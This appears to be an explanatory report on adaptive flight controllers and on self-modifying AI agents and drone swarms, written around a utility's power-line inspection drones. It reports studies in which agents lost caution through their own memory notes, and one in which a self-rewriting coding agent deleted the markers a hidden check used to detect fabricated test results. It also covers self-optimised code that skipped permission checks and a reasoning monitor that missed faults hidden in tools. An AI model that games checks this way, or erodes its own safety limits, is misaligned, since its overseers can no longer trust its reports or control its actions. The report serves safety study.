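
The flight tests involved much smaller changes than "self-modifying" suggests. The F-15's networks had 23 adjustable weights, and the simplest F/A-18 controller had essentially one parameter for pitch and one for roll. O'Connell and colleagues deliberately kept their main network frozen. They warn that adapting a whole network in flight is too slow for a drone's control loop and could produce unpredictable outputs that make the drone unstable.

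The tests were also short and closely supervised. Each scored run in the wind tunnel lasted six laps, or about 38 seconds. NASA tuned the F/A-18 controllers for a single speed and an altitude of 25,000 feet, partly to give the pilot room to recover. These successes support letting a controller adjust a few bounded numbers for a few minutes. They provide very little evidence about the safety of 50 drones that share new weights every week, and none about an agent that rewrites its inspection script.

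The utility could stay close to this evidence by resetting the adjustable numbers after every landing. Each flight would then begin with the tested policy, and a bad adjustment could not carry over to the next day or spread to another drone. A drone with a worn rotor would have to relearn the same correction on each flight, but that is a small drawback if it takes only seconds.

The same approach would not work for the model that reports hot joints. A flight controller can measure its tracking error many times a second, but the model gets no such signal when it misses a hot joint. Ageing equipment also changes over years rather than during one flight.

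## Does an adapting controller stay predictable?

The F-15 and F/A-18 tests ended without an accident, but an older NASA aircraft with an adaptive controller broke apart in flight. On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3, a rocket plane, climbed to about 266,000 feet and went into a spin on the way down. Its pilot, Major Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but the aircraft began to break up 24 seconds later and he died. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

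### How the X-15 set its own gains

The X-15 flew from dense air almost into space, where control surfaces have hardly any effect. Its controller, the MH-96, therefore changed its gains in flight, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. A higher gain makes an aircraft follow its reference model more closely, up to the point where the control loop starts to oscillate. The MH-96 raised each gain until a small oscillation appeared and lowered it when the oscillation grew. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, write the signal that drove the gain as

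y = |G_f·δ| − k_set

Here δ is the controller's output, G_f is a filter that passes only the frequencies where engineers expect instability, and k_set is the oscillation they tolerate. The gain rises when y is negative and falls when y is positive.

With this rule, engineers did not need to know the aerodynamics precisely. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the handling stayed the same even after technicians coated one tail surface with half an inch of experimental material. Pilots considered the aircraft better than the two fixed-gain X-15s, both outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. Only two persistent failures affected the system's performance in 65 flights.

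However, oscillation in the filter's band was only an indirect measure of stability, and NASA found several conditions in which it was misleading. Electrical noise in the band looked like oscillation, and on one flight it pushed the gains so low that the pilot switched to manual thrusters. In smooth flight, the aircraft moved so little that the gains drifted too high, and the controls shook briefly once it moved again. Large or rapid commands could also saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. On two flights, this briefly made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll.

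### The last flight of the X-15-3

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) traces the accident to the motor of a wingtip experiment, which started arcing a minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on for the computer behind Adams's flight instruments. He switched his main attitude indicator to a second, rarely used mode. He then banked too far in a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, and the nose began to drift to the right.

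Adams later took direct control of the thrusters with a separate stick. His inputs suggest he was reading the indicator as if it were still in its normal mode. Ground controllers had seen erratic data and acknowledged his report of the warning lights, but told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin.

The pilot came out of the spin upside down, in a dive of about 45 degrees. The X-15 was falling at 160,000 feet per minute into thickening air, which made its control surfaces more effective, so the gains needed to drop quickly. But the MH-96 had entered a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation, and according to NASA, this stopped the gain changer from reducing the pitch gain. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll and could move at no more than 26 degrees per second, so an oscillation in pitch could leave none of that movement for roll. The aircraft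 began to break up 17 seconds after the limit cycle started.

Barshi and colleagues list the adaptive system among the contributing factors. They say the arcing set off the accident, and they fault managers for not requiring environmental tests of experimental equipment. They also judge that the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it. Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he changed sticks, and doing so would probably have prevented the limit cycle. But they conclude that the loads from that oscillation destroyed the aircraft. The adaptive system therefore did not cause the spin on its own, but it probably took away the pilot's chance of surviving it.

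*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) similarly emphasises how failures in electrical power, flight control and instruments combined to affect the pilot's decisions. NASA has since borrowed from the X-15 design for the adaptive controller of its Space Launch System rocket, according to the agency's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

Little in the earlier record pointed to a fatal accident. There had been none in 64 flights, but by the 95% rule used for test hours, that rules out only fatal accident rates above about one in 21 flights.

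Dydek and colleagues asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface, and their reconstructed MH-96 reproduced the drift in heading, the dive and the limit cycle. Their replacement controller completed the flight. It splits the tracking error e into two parts and adapts only to

e_u = e − e_Δ

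where e_Δ is the error caused by actuators that have already reached their limits. Raising the gain can't reduce that part, so the controller shouldn't adapt to it.

This is a sensible fix for the fault NASA found. But Dydek and colleagues also claim that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe with the new controller, and one simulated failure is not enough evidence for that. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin, and it used a simple program in place of the pilot.

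### A stability proof that omits the fast dynamics

By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew certain facts about the structure of the aircraft or machine, which engineers call the *plant*. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what could happen when one of those facts was slightly wrong. The paper corrected errors in simulations that they had presented in 1982. Their plant was

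y = [2/(s + 1)] · [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] · u

where u is the command, y is the output and s stands for the rate of change over time. The designer knows only the first factor, which means dy/dt = −y + 2u. The second is a small extra lag that settles about 15 times faster, like the time a motor takes to change speed. The controller and its reference model are

u = k_r·r − k·y and dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r

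where r is the pilot's command. On the plant that the designer assumes, k_r = 1.5 and k = 1 match the reference model exactly, and every positive value of k is stable. With the extra lag included, a standard stability test requires

31 × 259 > 229 + 458k, so k < 17.0

The update rule does not include this limit. It adjusts both gains in proportion to the tracking error, as the roll-rate example in the previous section did. Rohrs and colleagues started k at 0.65, well inside the stable range, and tried different commands and disturbances:

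| Command r | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | becomes unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | settles |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | becomes unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | looks settled, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | looks settled, then becomes unstable |

Delay causes the failures in the first and third rows. At 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second), the output lags the command by half a cycle, or 180 degrees, so each correction has the wrong sign and increases the error. At 8 radians per second the lag is only 133 degrees. A designer can avoid the first case by keeping frequencies like 16.1 radians per second out of the commands, but has no control over the frequencies in the wind.

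The last two rows show *parameter drift*, which doesn't need a special frequency. Take the constant disturbance, which is like a sensor that always reads d too high. The controller pushes against the false reading, and the measured output settles at d/(1 + 2k). Since the target is zero, the update rule treats the whole reading as tracking error:

dk/dt = γd²/(1 + 2k)²

The right-hand side is always positive, so k can only rise. The measured error shrinks as k rises, so the system appears to improve as it approaches the limit. With γ = 1 and d = 3, k climbs from 0.65 to 17 in about 13 minutes. If the sensor error is ten times smaller, the climb takes about 22 hours. Rohrs and colleagues stress that reducing a persistent disturbance delays the instability but does not prevent it.

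In the second case, a drone that saves its gains from one 30-minute flight to the next would become unstable on about its 45th flight, even if nothing unusual happened that day. Resetting the gains after every flight would prevent this.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the adaptive algorithms then available were not a serious practical alternative to other methods. The proofs were correct, but no real machine satisfies their assumptions exactly. Altın and Barton found the same lack of robustness in adaptive *iterative learning control*, which improves a repeated manoeuvre from one attempt to the next rather than adapting continuously.

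### Why quiet flight is a problem

Suppose the plant above is flying steadily, with the output equal to the command. Then u = (k_r − k)·r, which depends on the gains only through their difference. The correct gains, 1.5 and 1, give u = 0.5r, but so do 18.5 and 18, which make the system unstable. Steady-flight data are the same for both pairs, so a small disturbance can push the gains from one pair towards the other without any visible effect.

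Engineers therefore ask for *persistent excitation*, meaning inputs that vary enough to separate the effect of each parameter. With w = (r, y), the condition is that over every period of length T,

(1/T) ∫ w·wᵀ dt ≥ αI for some α > 0

In steady flight at r = y = 2, every entry of the matrix on the left is 4, so its determinant is zero and the condition fails. The drone could meet the condition by wobbling on purpose, but a utility does not want that next to a live conductor. The wobble's frequency must also stay well below the frequencies where the omitted lag matters, or the wobble causes the first kind of instability.

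Without enough excitation, an adaptive system can show *bursting*. The gains drift during a long quiet period until the loop becomes unstable and the aircraft starts to shake. The shaking supplies the missing information, so the gains may return to reasonable values and the flight becomes smooth again before the drift resumes. An operator would see occasional violent shaking with no obvious cause, and might find nothing wrong in the flight log from the minutes before it.

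### The repairs and their limits

A dead zone, which the F-15 network also had, stops adaptation when the error is small. In the example with a constant sensor error of 3, a dead zone of 0.5 stops the drift at k = 2.5, far below the stability limit of 17. If the sensor error grows to 30, the same dead zone would stop the drift only at k = 29.5, after the system has become unstable. Engineers therefore need to know in advance how large the disturbance can get. They also have to accept that the controller will never correct errors smaller than the dead zone.

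*Projection* keeps each parameter inside a fixed range. If engineers cap k at 10, it can't drift to 17. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a smooth form of projection in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to prove robustness to dynamics left out of the model. Their proof covers linear plants that do not change over time and whose full state the controller can measure. A drone collecting ice changes over time, and its controller can't measure its full state exactly.

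The cap also depends on the dynamics the designer left out. In another simulation, Rohrs and colleagues replaced the extra lag with a slower, less damped one, 100/(s² + 8s + 100). The same stability test now requires k < 4.4, so a cap of 10 would no longer protect the aircraft. But a cap of 4 might prevent the controller from compensating for serious damage.

L1 adaptive control estimates the disturbance very quickly but passes the correction through a low-pass filter before it reaches the motors, so fast estimation doesn't lead to fast, destabilising commands. Rohrs and colleagues had rejected filters on the plant's output or on the tracking error, but L1 control filters the command itself. Critics object that the filter also delays useful corrections, and that with very fast estimation the scheme behaves almost like a fixed linear controller. In the Neural-Fly wind-tunnel tests, L1 control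 helped much more in varying wind than in strong steady wind.

Later methods can handle the original counterexample. The controller in *Robust Sampled-Data Adaptive Control of the Rohrs Counterexamples*, for instance, stabilises the plant and follows its sinusoidal command, so the counterexample did not prove that robust adaptation is impossible. But this is weak evidence that the controller would handle other omitted dynamics, because its designers already knew what the earlier method had missed.

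### What a learning network forgets

The MH-96 adjusted three gains and kept no record of earlier flights, so it had little learned behavior to lose. A neural network stores all its responses in the same weights, so an update that improves its response to one situation can worsen its response to another. Ordinary gradient descent does not prevent this unless the training data still include the other situation. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Responses to rare emergencies are the most vulnerable because such emergencies seldom appear in recent data.

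Suppose that the utility's drones start with a response that cancels 90% of a gust. The fleet then has six months of calm weather. Reacting quickly to small jolts uses battery power and brings no benefit on a calm day, so each weekly update weakens the response by 5%. Now a gust arrives that would accelerate an uncorrected drone at 3 m/s² for two seconds, which moves it 6 m:

| Weeks of calm weather | Share of the gust cancelled | Sideways movement |
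|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.6 m |
| 4 | 73% | 1.6 m |
| 8 | 60% | 2.4 m |
| 12 | 49% | 3.1 m |
| 26 | 24% | 4.6 m |

The drones keep 3 m from the conductor, so after 12 weeks the gust can push them into it. The 5% is an assumption, and the real figure could be much lower or higher. Every weekly report during those 12 weeks would show improvement, because the drones use less power and inspect as many joints as before. A release check based on recent missions would therefore approve each update. All 50 drones share the policy, so the first storm would test all of them at once. A safety filter could still prevent the collision if its proof allows for gusts of this size.

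The usual remedy is *replay*, in which engineers mix old examples into each round of training. But if the system keeps only the latest 10,000 missions and the fleet flies 200 a day, the last gust disappears from the store after 50 calm days. Even if gusts make up 0.1% of the stored examples, 77% of random batches of 256 contain none. Engineers would do better to reserve a fixed share of every batch for emergencies, but this only covers emergencies that somebody has recorded or simulated.

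They can also penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old skills:

L_total = L_new + (λ/2) Σ F_i(θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i* is the approved value of weight i, F_i estimates how much the old skills depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A large λ preserves the gust response but leaves the drone less able to learn about snow. If F_i is estimated from data on calm flights, the weights for gusts will look unimportant.

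Networks that train for a long time may also lose the ability to learn, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. One cause occurs in a common type of unit that outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. If updates push z below zero for every input, the output and gradient are always zero, and the unit stops learning. If 2% of the active units became inactive in this way each month, about half would still be active after three years. The drones might then fly well in familiar weather but fail to adapt to a new kind of damage, even though such adaptation is the reason for letting them learn.

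Engineers can reset the units of a neural network that contribute least, so that those units can learn again. After six months of calm weather, though, these may include the units that respond to gusts, so resetting them can make the controller forget how to handle gusts.

Kim and colleagues' method for weak motors and the 2026 fall-recovery policy, both described in the previous section, avoided these problems by keeping their weights fixed in flight. They therefore provide no evidence of how quickly a network that updates its weights would forget.

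### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning adds another risk because finding better actions requires sometimes trying ones with unpredictable results. Suppose each drone makes ten decisions a second and chooses one in 1,000 at random. That is 36 random commands per flight hour for each drone and 1,800 for the fleet. If one in 100,000 of these commands leads to a collision, the utility loses a drone about every 56 hours of fleet operation. Exploring in simulation puts no drones at risk, but the simulator may not include the fault or weather that made further learning necessary. The utility could instead explore only far from the line, but the drones would learn less about flying close to it.

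The reward function can also make the policy less safe, even without random commands. Suppose the drone earns 1 point for each joint it inspects and loses 1,000 for a crash. If cutting a corner lets it inspect one more joint per mission but adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of crashing, its average score rises by half a point per mission. At 200 missions a day, the fleet would have an extra crash every ten days. The update rule would be working as designed, but the engineers would have set the crash penalty too low.

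The X-15 had a simple version of this problem. Its engineers wanted stability, but its gain changer responded to the size of an oscillation in one frequency band. When that signal no longer matched the aircraft's stability, the controller kept following it. Shield AI's engineers could correct their overly aggressive X-62A agent on the ground, but a policy that updates during flight leaves no time for such a correction.

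### What engineers can prove

For a controller with a few parameters, engineers can often prove that the tracking error stays within a stated limit if they bound the disturbance, the dynamics omitted from the model and the range of each parameter. They must also limit how fast the parameters change, because a loop that is stable at every fixed parameter value may still be unstable while the parameter is changing. The proofs no longer apply if any of these bounds is exceeded, and damage is one of the most likely causes.

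For a neural network, engineers can limit the distance between the current weights and the approved ones. If L is the most that the command can change per unit of change in the weights, then for any input x

|π_θ(x) − π_θ(0)(x)| ≤ L·‖θ − θ(0)‖

This bound holds for every update rule that respects the limit, whatever the data. But the value of L that engineers can prove for a large network is usually so high that the bound allows almost any command unless the weights barely move. The bound also guarantees only that the new policy is close to the old one, so a small change in the wrong place could still make a drone lose its gust response.

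Forgetting is easier to measure than to rule out by proof. A laboratory could train a flight policy on six months of calm flight logs, save a copy every two weeks and test each copy in a wind tunnel against the same 300 gusts. If a copy stays within 3 m every time, the laboratory can be 95% confident that its failure rate for gusts of that kind is no higher than 1%. At one gust a minute, testing each copy takes five hours.

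The laboratory should repeat the test with a policy that trains on reserved gust data, one that resets after every landing, and one that never changes. It should also include a weak motor, which slows the drone's response, and leave that fault out of the reserved data. If replaying the reserved data preserves the response to gusts but the drones get worse at handling the weak motor, engineers can use replay to protect only the responses to emergencies they thought to record.

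## Do agents that rewrite their own memory or code keep their safety limits?

Adding a note to a language-model agent's memory may change how the agent responds to a dangerous order, even though it doesn't overwrite old skills the way retraining a network can. In most experiments so far, agents became less cautious after modifying themselves, but the causes differ and some remedies work well.

A typical agent starts a job by searching its store of notes, M, for the few that look most relevant to the task x. It then gives the model the task and those notes together:

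y = π_w([x; M(x)])

Here w is the model's weights, which stay fixed, and y is the resulting plan or action. After the job, the agent has the model summarise what worked and adds the summary to M.

An agent can also save a small program as a reusable *tool*, rearrange its *workflow* (the order in which it calls models and tools) or rewrite its own source code. It can make these changes between jobs or during one. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-agent, which mainly changes its own tools, was the first software agent to keep revising itself while it worked.

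### Learning from ordinary household jobs

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents practise 269 harmless tasks in a simulated home and keep notes on them in memory. Every 20 steps, the team tested the agents on 269 hazardous instructions, such as pouring water on an alarm clock and turning it on. None of the hazardous tasks entered the agents' memory.

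The share of hazardous instructions that the agents carried out rose early and then levelled off, and none of the seven models returned to its starting level. For five of them, the team also ran a control without notes:

| Model | No notes | Longer instructions, no notes | With its own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1% | 26.8% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 32.3% |
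| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | 16.0% | 24.5% |

To test whether any long prompt makes a model overlook its instructions, Zhao and colleagues removed the notes and lengthened the standing instructions by the same amount. The rates stayed close to those without notes, so the content of the notes seems to matter. However, GPT-4o wrote the extra instructions and included constraints, which may have made some agents more careful. Irrelevant notes of the same length would have been a cleaner control.

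Some of the increases are small. Qwen3-235B carried out only seven more of the 269 instructions, which could be chance. But in a related test with a fixed set of notes, all seven models got worse on all three safety benchmarks, which is hard to attribute to chance. The decline can also stay small over a long run. Over more than 800 steps of web tasks, Qwen3-32B's rate rose from about 52% to just over 55%.

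### Why success might make an agent less careful

Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the content of the notes. Notes about finished jobs describe how to proceed but rarely when to stop. Suppose the utility's planning agent rightly turns a drone back on 2% of missions. If it retrieves three past missions at random, 94% of the time it will see only completed ones and plan the next mission without an example of turning back.

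Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, agents behaved less safely when they retrieved more notes at a time, even though each note was harmless. The second added notes from 50 harmful tasks. Safety kept getting worse when these notes recorded only how the agent had carried out the tasks, but declined much less when they included refusals. However, GPT-4o then succeeded less often at ordinary web tasks. This would be a problem for the utility, because an agent with many memories of turning back might turn back in a light breeze, and engineers would be tempted to delete those memories.

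The explanation does not cover every case. Reviewers read the household cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour, and found that in 18% to 39% of them, depending on the model, the notes had mainly taught the agent to format its output correctly. Without the notes, the agent had failed to produce a usable plan, and the test had counted that failure as safe. The original scores had therefore overstated these agents' caution, which the notes did not reduce.

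*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes how notes can also lose the circumstances in which they were true. The utility's agent might turn "disregard hot readings at this tower in the afternoon" into "disregard hot readings in the afternoon". To prevent this, the agent would have to store the tower and the reason along with the advice. Adding memories of refusals would not correct the rule.

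In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in newer models. They ran Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna as personal assistants to a fictional user, comparing a copy of each that could revise its instructions, memory or tools with a copy that could not. When the memory changed, failures often occurred because the agent had lost track of where or when a piece of information applied.

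In the team's main result, the self-modifying agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the fixed agents failed none. The zero is largely a product of the method, because the team used an automatic search to find tests that the fixed agent passed. Across all the tests that the search tried, the self-modifying agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and the fixed agents failed 833 (24%). This comparison is fairer but still biased against the self-modifying agents, because the search kept rewriting tests to make those agents fail. The gap of eight percentage points is similar to the average rise of 6.5 points in the household table.

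*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B that saved notes to its memory during three rounds of software repairs. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before the repairs and 54.4% afterwards. Telling the model to treat its notes as reference material, not rules, raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

Shao and colleagues also found that a single event could be enough to change an agent's behavior. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it was granting refunds freely. The team measured this on only ten test questions, but the result suggests that operators can't rely on a gradual decline as a warning.

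### Faults in tools and workflows

In Das and colleagues' selected tests, agents that revised their tools failed most often, at 56%, compared with 39% for agents that revised their instructions and 37% for those that revised their memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only if the caller asked it to. The researchers also built a monitor that checks the model's written reasoning and blocks suspicious outputs. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 55% of the harmful outputs from agents with revised tools, because the fault was in the tool's code and the reasoning could look harmless.

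Shao and colleagues gave agents built on eight models a routine job in which they might write a tool, then a riskier job in which they could reuse it. On average, the agents did the second job unsafely 65.5% of the time. The share caused by reusing tools is unclear, because the same models might write equally insecure code if they started afresh each time.

Their workflow experiment has a simpler explanation than lost caution. An agent refused 36.3% of malicious coding requests at first, and only 5.6% after 20 rounds of automatic changes to its workflow. The new workflow asked the same model for three answers and chose the best. If the three answers were independent, and the agent chose a real answer whenever there was one, it would refuse only when all three were refusals:

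0.363³ = 0.048, or 4.8%

Selection alone could therefore explain nearly all of the drop. Answers to the same request are probably not fully independent, but the team found that the selection step favored more detailed and more harmful solutions. If the utility's planner drafted three routes and chose the one that covered the most joints, it would discard a cautious route in the same way.

### An agent that removed the evidence

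In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own program. In each round, an agent studied a log of its performance, proposed an improvement and edited its code, while the underlying language model stayed the same. The team tested each new version and kept every one that could still edit code. Later rounds could start from any of these, but were more likely to start from versions with high scores and few descendants. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the problems on a software-repair benchmark, up from 20%.

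The team ran everything in isolated environments and found no harmful behaviour in the versions it produced. But the runs rewarded coding ability, so they are weak evidence about safety.

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to use successive self-modifications to remove a fault in which the language model sometimes made up a test run with passing results. Their software added special markers to the record of each real tool use, and a hidden check looked for the same markers in the model's own text, where they would indicate a fabrication. After two modifications, one version reached a perfect score of 2.0, but it had removed the markers despite instructions to leave them alone, so the check could no longer detect fabrications. Another version scored 1.67 without cheating.

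The team scored each version on only three tasks, so the experiment can't show how common such cheating is, but they noticed more of it when the agents could see the checking code. If the utility rewarded its planning agent for reducing false alarms, the agent could earn the reward by recording fewer hot readings. Engineers should therefore keep the log and the program that scores it where the agent can't edit them.

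### Code that passed the old tests

An agent can also make its code unsafe by removing a check that was unnecessary at the time. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite programs that check permission before acting. The aim was to make the programs cheaper to run while keeping them correct, and every version had to pass the full set of tests. Some versions saved money by storing an earlier permission and checking again only when the permission's version number changed.

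After four rounds, the team changed the rules so that someone further up the chain could withdraw a permission without altering that number. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 then allowed unauthorised actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to block permitted work instead, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. The original programs all stayed correct too, because they checked permission each time.

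The utility could easily have the same problem. Suppose its inspection script requests clearance from the control room before each tower, and an agent rewrites it to request clearance only once per mission to save time. The new script passes every test until the control room starts withdrawing clearance during missions. Storing more memories about caution would not prevent this failure.

Whether the unsafe code kept running depended on how the system chose between versions. In 22 of 48 longer runs, the system kept choosing an unsafe program because of that program's old scores, although a correct one was in storage. When the team retested the stored programs under the new rules, none of the 48 runs ended with a program that failed the main tests. Five of the final programs still failed tests that the team had written separately, three of them by allowing unauthorised actions.

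Some systems also keep the current program if every proposed replacement fails, even when the current program has failed too. In 14 such cases, keeping the current program never restored safety, while returning to the original always did. In the main experiment, every program was correct at the end when the system used full testing and could return to any version that passed the current tests. These programs still cost over 43% less to run on average, not counting testing.

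This is the strongest evidence for gated updates for agents, but it supports them only if the gate retests the version already in use whenever the rules change and the system stops if no version passes. The method also needs a reliable test. A program can check whether the control room gave clearance, but determining whether an agent was right to ignore a warm joint is much harder.

*SafeEvolve* (2026) is further evidence that agents can modify themselves without becoming less cautious, at least when their designers aim the changes at safety. The updates that passed its check mostly helped agents finish a legitimate task after spotting a malicious instruction. Agents also safely abandoned slightly more tasks. For models that do retrain their weights, *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) proposes keeping the part of the network that supports safe behaviour close to its original state.

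### How much of this applies to drones

These results probably apply to a planning agent on the ground, which has much the same design as the agents in the experiments. They apply much less to flight control, which runs too fast for a large language model and usually adjusts numerical settings instead of written notes. A frozen safety filter would keep a drone 3 m from a conductor even if its plan would take it closer. The duties most at risk are therefore those that the filter doesn't enforce, such as asking for clearance, turning back in doubtful weather and reporting a suspicious joint.

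Another limitation is that most of the experiments counted how often an agent refused a harmful request, which the utility's staff rarely make. The staff need an agent to notice when a reasonable request has become dangerous, and a model that is good at refusing harmful requests can still be bad at this.

Work on robots that revise themselves is at an earlier stage. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) adds a risk that software agents don't have, "body drift". It proposes putting each update through a series of checks that limit the size of the change, test it in simulation, confirm that protected safety skills have not got worse, and compare the result with the operator's intentions.

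*DynaHarness* (2026) describes a robot agent that gains new capabilities between rounds of trials. In one round, 27 of 40 test cells gained at least five successes over the frozen version, and three lost a few. One change to how the robot handles drawers had its intended local effect, but the overall score stayed at 76.0%, so the change did not meet the requirement to raise it. These figures count completed tasks and do not measure dangerous actions.

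Language models can also write the rules that each drone in a swarm follows. Rules written before take-off and left unchanged until landing are a frozen policy. Rules that the model rewrites between missions can go through a gate. Rewriting them during a mission is riskier, partly because the drones may not all switch at once. For example, passing oncoming drones on the right is safe if every drone does it, and so is passing on the left. But if the rule changes from right to left during a flight, a drone using the old rule and one using the new rule would steer into each other's path. None of the experiments above tested a swarm in which a language model rewrote the controller, so they don't show how often such a model would make this kind of mistake.

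### A trial on real drones

A laboratory could test all this with ten small drones in a netted hall with dummy conductors. An agent would plan their inspections, write their coordination rules, and revise its own notes and code after each of 400 missions. Every 20 missions, the researchers would test a frozen copy of the agent, so that the original couldn't learn from the tests. The tests would include an order to fly too close to the conductors, a failing battery and a joint that is only slightly warm.

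The laboratory should compare five versions of the agent:

- the original, which never changes
- one that learns freely
- one that receives irrelevant notes of the same length
- one that keeps a fixed share of memories about turning back
- one whose every change must pass the current tests

The researchers should count needless refusals as well as dangerous actions. They should also record separately when the agent fails to produce a valid plan, so that they don't mistake those failures for caution.

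The laboratory would need about 640 tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise as large as GPT-4o's in the household study, at the usual 5% significance level. At five minutes per test, ten drones flying separately could finish one version in a little over five hours. Testing all five versions at all 20 checkpoints would take more than 500 hours, so the laboratory might run the full set only at the beginning, middle and end. Halfway through, it should also let the control room start withdrawing clearance during flights, because GPT-5.6 Sol's programs passed every test until the rules changed.

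## Does a swarm contain a fault or spread it?

When one of the utility's 50 drones fails, the fault can spread to the other 49, because they fly near it, use its messages and may copy its policy. The other drones can also take over its towers, and supporters of swarms often cite this as evidence that large numbers make a group robust.

Winfield and Nembrini (2005) pointed out in *Safety in Numbers* that researchers assert the robustness of swarms more often than they test it. The paper examined a robot swarm that stays together by radio and surrounds a beacon. It listed six faults a robot could have and five things the swarm had to do, which gives 30 combinations. The fault made no difference in 15, did minor harm in nine, and in the other six could stop the swarm from moving.

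All six cases involved a robot that had stopped moving but still took part in the radio network. A robot with no power was almost harmless, because the others steered around it. But when only a robot's motors had failed, the others still treated it as a member of the group and stayed close to it, so it acted as an anchor. Winfield and Nembrini still concluded that it is fair to call swarms robust.

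### Ten robots and a beacon

Winfield's later work was less favourable. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield used ten small wheeled robots, called e-pucks, which had to move as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot avoids its neighbours at short range, and turns back towards the group if it has avoided nobody for 2.5 seconds. A robot can sense whether the beacon's light reaches it, but not the beacon's direction. When the light reaches it, the robot keeps slightly farther from its neighbours. This difference moves the group towards the beacon, but only if at least five robots take part.

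The researchers made robots fail during the run and measured the *self-repair time*, which is how long the rest of the group took to get clear of them. They ran each case ten times:

| Fault | Mean self-repair time |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass the same spot at normal speed) | 328 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with failed motors only | 879 s |
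| Two robots with failed motors only | 1,279 s, and 4 of 10 runs failed |

To extend these results to other group sizes, Bjerknes and Winfield treated the swarm as a *k-out-of-N system*, which works as long as at least k of its N units do. If robots fail independently at an average rate of λ, the chance that the swarm still works after time t is

P = Σ C(N, i) · (e^(−λt))^i · (1 − e^(−λt))^(N−i), summed from i = k to N

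Here e^(−λt) is the chance that one robot is still working, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i working robots out of N. The average time to failure, eight hours, comes from a two-year record of 13 other robots. With N = 10 and k = 5, the swarm has a 99.5% chance of still working after 100 minutes, 84% after four hours and 29% after eight.

In this version of the model, extra robots always help, because five are enough however many there are. But it leaves out the anchoring. A larger swarm is wider and also moves more slowly, so its self-repair time grows in proportion to N, at about 88 seconds per robot. The trials also suggested that the swarm could free itself only if no more than a tenth of its robots had failed. Bjerknes and Winfield therefore set k at 0.9N and calculated the chance that the swarm stays within that limit during one self-repair time. They give a reliability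 of 50% for 40 robots that fail every eight hours on average. The table applies their formula to other sizes:

| Robots | Self-repair time | Reliability, one failure per 8 hours | Reliability, one failure per 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 97% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 29 min | 89% | 99% |
| 40 | 59 min | 51% | 98% |
| 50 | 73 min | 27% | 96% |
| 100 | 147 min | under 0.1% | 63% |

The figures for large swarms are rough. The 90% rule comes from trials with only ten robots, and the model assumes every failure is of the worst kind. Still, if larger swarms take longer to repair themselves and have more frequent failures, there must be a size at which repairs can't keep up with failures.

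How far this applies to the utility depends on what its drones need from one another. Bjerknes and Winfield limit their k-out-of-N argument to tasks that depend on several robots interacting. A drone can inspect a tower by itself, so losing ten drones would mostly slow the work down. But if the drones also relay radio messages along the line, and each can reach only the next, one failure breaks the chain, so that job needs every drone to work (k equals N).

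### When all 50 drones share a fault

Winfield and Nembrini also argued that a swarm has no common point of failure, because no central controller runs it. This holds for the random hardware faults they analysed, but they excluded design errors. If 50 drones run the same policy, they all share any error in it.

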